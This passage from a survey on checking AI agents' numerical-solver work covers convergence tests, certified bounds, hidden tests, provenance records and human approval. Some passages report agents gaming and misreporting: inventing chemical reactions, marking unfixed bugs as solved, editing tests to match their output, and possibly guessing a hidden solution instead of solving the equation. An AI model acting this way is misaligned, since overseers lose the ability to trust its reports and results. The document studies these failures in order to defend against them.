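3. Give the solver this source and the end temperatures, but not the solution.
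4. Compare the computed temperatures with sin(πx) on several grids. If the method is second-order, the error should fall fourfold each time the spacing is halved.

The usual second-order formula replaces −u″ at point j with (2uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁ − uⱼ₊₁)/h², where h is the spacing. With this source, the computed temperature is sin(πx) multiplied by (πh/2)² / sin²(πh/2), which is about 1 + π²h²/12, so the error is proportional to h². If the programmer types 2h² instead of h², every computed temperature doubles.

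| Spacing | Correct program: error at the peak | Faulty program: computed peak | Change from previous grid | Faulty program: error at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 2.0165 | – | 1.0165 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 2.0041 | 0.0124 | 1.0041 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | 2.0010 | 0.0031 | 1.0010 |

The correct program passes, but the faulty one also converges, and the changes in its result from one grid to the next shrink by the same factor of four. Someone relying on a grid study would estimate its error as a third of the last change, about 0.001, when the real error is 1.

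*FrFNO* (2026) describes such a test of a solver for unusual diffusion equations. With the solution sin(πx) sin(πy), the diffusion part showed an order of 2.000. When the test included a first-order method for advection, the order approached 1, as it should. An agent therefore has to write down the expected order before the test, because otherwise it can explain away almost any result.

A rod with u = x² would be a poor test because the second-order formula reproduces x² exactly, leaving no error to measure. The function sin(πx) is zero at both ends, so a program that ignores the end temperatures and always uses zero would still pass. A poor choice of solution can also make a correct solver fail. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), the first manufactured solution for a flow solver gave an order of −0.06, meaning that the errors grew on finer grids. Changing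 an exponent in that solution's formula raised the order to 1.99.

Agents can do much of this work. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* describes an agent that writes symbolic code for the solution and the source, then runs the convergence study. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) also uses computer algebra to derive the sources for a collection of solvers, which avoids mistakes from deriving them by hand.

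A test with a manufactured solution can't detect a wrong physical model. If the real rod loses heat through its sides, the equation −u″ = f lacks a term, but the program still solves that equation correctly and passes. The test also can't detect a wrong conductivity in the later production run, or a grid that is fine enough for a smooth sine curve but too coarse for the real problem.

### Guaranteed bounds on one result

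Dovelos's method tests the result itself. A written specification states the geometry, the conductivities and the boundary conditions. The solver returns a voltage field, and a separate program finds a matching current that conserves charge. Two classical energy principles guarantee that any voltage field with the right boundary values gives a lower bound on the electrode's impedance, and that any charge-conserving current gives an upper bound. A small checker computes both bounds and allows for rounding, so the true impedance for the specified problem must lie between them.

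Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver. The true impedance is 93.95 Ω.

| Bug | Computed impedance |
|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 Ω |
| Voltage applied only to the bottom of the electrode | 390.9 Ω |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 Ω |
| A geometric weight missing | 0.393 Ω |
| A factor of 2π missing | 590.0 Ω |

All five faulty programs converged as the grid became finer, but the checker caught them all. The insulated boundary was the hardest error to detect because the result was only 0.2% off. The checker rejected that program because the voltages on the boundary did not match the specification.

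The checker also confirmed that a solver written by Claude Opus 5.5 was accurate to within 0.1%. A program by the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B never used the boundary values in its equations and was wrong by a factor of 1.5 million, yet its results also converged. A rough estimate of the impedance would have revealed this error but missed four of the five planted bugs.

Grid studies can also give an error band that is slightly too narrow, even when the solver is correct. With the established package FEniCSx on an ordinary grid, the band ended at 93.9499 Ω, just below the true value of 93.9503 Ω. A larger safety factor would have widened the band enough to include the true value.

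These bounds are the strongest check in this section, but Dovelos demonstrated them on a single linear, steady problem. They also depend on the specification, so if an agent writes it and gets a conductivity wrong, the checker will certify the wrong answer.

Where no exact solution or bound exists, an agent can substitute its result into the original equation and measure what is left over (the residual), as *AutoNumerics* (2026) does. The residual can be small even when the result is inaccurate, and this check can't reveal that the agent chose the wrong equation.

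### Reference codes and hidden tests

The most practical way to check an agent's results is often to compare them with those of an established program for the same problem, as CLASS was for the Boltzmann solver. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight projects in which agents maintained, improved or rewrote scientific software, mostly in biology. The agents did best when people could compare their work with an external reference. In one project, an agent replaced the neural-network library that a prediction tool used, changing nearly 10,000 lines, and the new version reproduced the old predictions within small tolerances.

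The study is not a neutral sample, because two OpenAI researchers led it and the contributors reported their own results, but its warnings are still useful. Small artificial data sets sped up the work, but real data repeatedly exposed cases that the artificial data had missed. The contributors also found that they could not rely on an agent's claim to have finished.

Matching a reference has a drawback too, because an exact match reproduces the reference's errors. An agent that had matched the published workshop model exactly would have copied its misplaced crane.

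A check loses much of its value if the agent can see the expected answer or edit the test. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) therefore keeps its manufactured solutions on the evaluator's side. In one task, the agent must return values of the hidden solution, sin(2πx) sin(2πy), on a 100 by 100 grid. But the source term can reveal the solution. For pure diffusion, the source would be 8π² times the solution, so an agent could guess the formula and return its values without solving the equation. A sum of several different functions would be harder to guess.

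In a research project, the harness can protect tests with ordinary file permissions. It should store them where the agent can't write, run them on the exact files the agent submits, and hold back a few cases for a single final check. The agent learns something about a case from every failure message, so a case it has used to guide several repairs is no longer an independent test.

### Evidence from the wrong version

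A result can be correct but describe a different design from the one being evaluated. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plate that cools a battery. The plate must stay at or below 40 °C, with a pressure drop of no more than 45 kPa. The current design has eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide, and an agent proposes twelve channels of 1.6 mm. In the example's simple model, the current design reaches 43.2 °C and 98 kPa, and the proposed one reaches 39.4 °C and 40 kPa.

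Suppose the agent changes the geometry but the solver still reads the old mesh, the grid that fills the channels. The run converges, but its report describes the old design. In this case someone would notice, because the old design fails both limits. The error is more dangerous if a later revision makes the plate worse, because the report would then show a pass based on the design it replaced.

Wang and colleagues list several related faults. The design program may report a successful save even though the channel width has not changed from 1.5 mm. Two reports may agree only because they used the same faulty mesh. A colleague may change the official design while the agent's job is running. The agent may also resume interrupted work from a checkpoint that contains the old geometry.

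Their remedy is a chain of records:

- Every geometry, mesh and input file has a revision number, and any change creates a new revision.
- Each mesh names the geometry it came from, each job names the files it actually read, and each report names the job and the operating conditions.
- Each approval names the revisions and rules behind it. Just before the change takes effect, the system compares them with the current ones.

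If the design has changed, the old result stays on file as evidence about the old revision, but it can't support the new one. File names alone aren't enough to match a result to a revision, because a new mesh can replace an old one under the same name. AutoMOOSE keeps some of the necessary records by giving each run its own folder with the input, log, results, random seed and solver path. That path can later lead to a different build, so a version number or checksum would be safer.

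Wang and colleagues tested only parts of their proposal, on local prototypes that included real OpenFOAM runs. None of the 29 hazardous changes they tested passed the checks. They describe this result as agreement with a fixed list of cases, not as a probability of safety. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The tests also exposed faults in the prototypes, including a component that reported a match after the system had already recorded a mismatch. Nobody has yet shown that the full scheme prevents errors in a working engineering office.

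### Reviewing the inputs before the run

People can review an agent's work most easily when it is in a readable form. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for nuclear engineering that includes a step for this kind of review. The agent prepares input for SAM, an Argonne National Laboratory program that computes how coolant and heat move through a whole reactor. Preparing one model by hand can take days or weeks because the numbers are scattered across reports, drawings and spreadsheets.

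AutoSAM first lists the names and values it extracts from these documents in a plain text file. An expert can correct this file and add to it before the agent converts it to SAM's input format. At this stage, the expert can check values such as a pipe diameter without knowing SAM's syntax, and corrections take almost no computing time. The agent also lists missing data, which a reader could easily overlook, and labels the values it has assumed.

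AutoSAM used all the data from structured files such as spreadsheets and extracted about 88% of what it needed from PDF text, leaving gaps for the expert to fill. In four test cases, from a single pipe to the main loop of a molten salt reactor, the resulting models ran and behaved as expected. The 88% measures only how complete the extraction was. Testing how well experts catch errors would require planting wrong values in the file and counting how many they notice.

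### Supervising agents on numerical libraries

Christopher Rackauckas maintains SciML, a family of more than 200 Julia packages for scientific computing. In *The use of Claude Code in SciML repos* (2025), he describes running 32 agent processes on one server for about a month.

The harder mathematical work mostly failed. Rackauckas asked an agent to translate five standard test problems, each with a public description and working Fortran code. After almost a week of computing, two translations bore little resemblance to the original problems, two had wrong mathematics, and one was usable after Rackauckas rewrote part of it. In a chemistry problem, the agent stopped translating after equation 11 and filled in the remaining species, up to number 66, with invented "generic" reactions, and such a program can run without an error message.

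Another task was to find old bug reports that no longer applied. Many of the reports concerned code that ran but gave a wrong result, yet the agent ran the code, saw that it didn't crash, and marked the bug as solved. A second agent checked 18 of the claims that a bug was solved and rated 17 as correct. Rackauckas looked up one of those 17 and found that the report was about something else.

The agents did much better on routine work. They replaced general import statements with exact lists of the functions each package uses. Automatic tests checked the lists for missing or unnecessary entries, and Rackauckas still read the changes before accepting them. The agents also fixed small interface faults and traced a stalled test to the package that had caused it.

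A newer version of Claude wrote the Boltzmann solver that Anthropic described in 2026, so Rackauckas's 2025 conclusion that Claude couldn't solve any hard problem is out of date. Rackauckas's advice on supervision has lasted better. In *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, Rackauckas (2026) reports tens to hundreds of proposed changes a day, many of them successful, and attributes getting better results than other people to knowing the code and the subject.

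Automatic tests can also create work for people. According to SciML's *How do you make contributing easier while demanding more from the code?* (2026), faults in other groups' packages often leave SciML's tests failing. A newcomer can't tell whether a failure is a known problem or the result of the latest change. An agent would face the same difficulty and might try to fix code that was never broken.

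### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Human review misses many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which journal reviewers received papers with planted errors. In one trial, 203 reviewers caught about one in three of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training helped only a little. These reviewers read finished papers, so an expert with access to the input files and the solver should do better, but the trials don't show by how much.

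Evidence from software is harder to interpret. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, based on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the benchmark. The figure for human reviewers is 50%, but this doesn't measure how good they are, because half of the bugs were chosen from those that people had found before the code was merged. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people missed, so together they found 82.1% (50% + 32.1%). This suggests that an agent is a useful second reviewer.

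Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because similar models make similar mistakes. A panel of nine model judges from seven families was equivalent to about two independent votes.

Review also takes time. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), people exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by AI than on code written by people. Schwartz went through more than 110 drafts to get one correct physics paper.

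Whether a review is worthwhile depends on four numbers: the chance p of an error, the share c of errors that the review catches, the loss L from an error that escapes, and the cost K of the review. It pays if

p × c × L > K.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. If the check catches every error, it saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, the threshold rises to 13.5%. In solver work, the loss from a missed error is often much larger than ten hours. An unnoticed wrong boundary condition can waste a month of computing or end up in a safety report, and then even an imperfect review is worth the time.

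### What should need approval?

People's time is best spent on decisions that the automatic checks take for granted.

| Decision | Why a person should approve it |
|---|---|
| Equations, boundary conditions and physical inputs | Convergence and grid studies can't show that these fit the question |
| Accuracy target | It depends on what the result is for, and loosening it is the easiest way to finish |
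| Changes to tests, tolerances or reference data | Agents have changed tests to match their own output |
| Large compute budgets | One misunderstanding can multiply the cost many times over |

The agent doesn't need approval for routine choices, such as the time step or a relaxation factor, if it stays within the target and the budget. It can also call a scan or bisection tool to do the search.

A compute budget works best as a limit on the next run. Suppose a three-dimensional simulation takes 10 core-hours, and each halving of the grid spacing multiplies that by 16. The next two refinements would take 160 and 2,560 core-hours. With a limit of 200 core-hours per run, the agent can do the first without asking but needs a person's approval for the second. Its request should include the current estimated error so the person can judge whether more accuracy is worth the money.

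The harness can enforce these limits through permissions. In AutoMOOSE, every agent may read logs and results, but only one may start or stop simulations. Wang and colleagues tie each permission to specific inputs and a specific design revision, so that it lapses if either changes. If a permission lapses while a long job is running, the system lets the job finish but quarantines the results until it has checked them against the current design.

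Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer can refuse. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a 280-run experiment on AI-assisted social science, counts a run as successfully contained if the lead researcher declines to publish because of a design flaw. A project that measures its agents only by the studies they finish would count the same decision as a failure.

NASA-STD-7009B, NASA's standard for models and simulations, which Wang and colleagues cite, offers some support for this division of work. It emphasises the intended use of a model, the evidence for the model and the conditions under which it applies. An agent most needs outside judgement on these same points. The standard covers models in general, so a laboratory that lets agents run them still has to write its own rules for permissions, budgets and changes to tests.

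### Where lighter review is enough

Checking every step by hand would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. Lighter review makes sense when an oracle is independent of the agent, covers the cases that matter and is out of the agent's reach. If a rewritten program must match the old one's output byte for byte, a computer can compare thousands of cases and a person can read a small sample of the changes. Li and colleagues found such work the easiest to check, and found that human effort grew as projects changed more of the software or its scientific behaviour.

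When results agree closely but not exactly, someone still has to judge whether the differences matter. One project in the collection rewrote a program that matches RNA fragments to a genome, and the new version agreed with the old one on 99.8% of a test set. Whether the remaining 0.2% is harmless depends on which fragments differ and what a biologist wants to know.

Even a strong oracle for the numbers doesn't check the conclusions drawn from them. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a hand audit of five papers written by AI systems, which found one wrong number out of 618. Claims that went further than the experiments were more common, such as a statement about "linear classifiers" in a study that had tested only one. Similarly, an agent that has correctly computed the cavity flow at a single Reynolds number could claim that the result holds for cavity flows in general, and comparing its numbers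 with a reference code would not catch this error.
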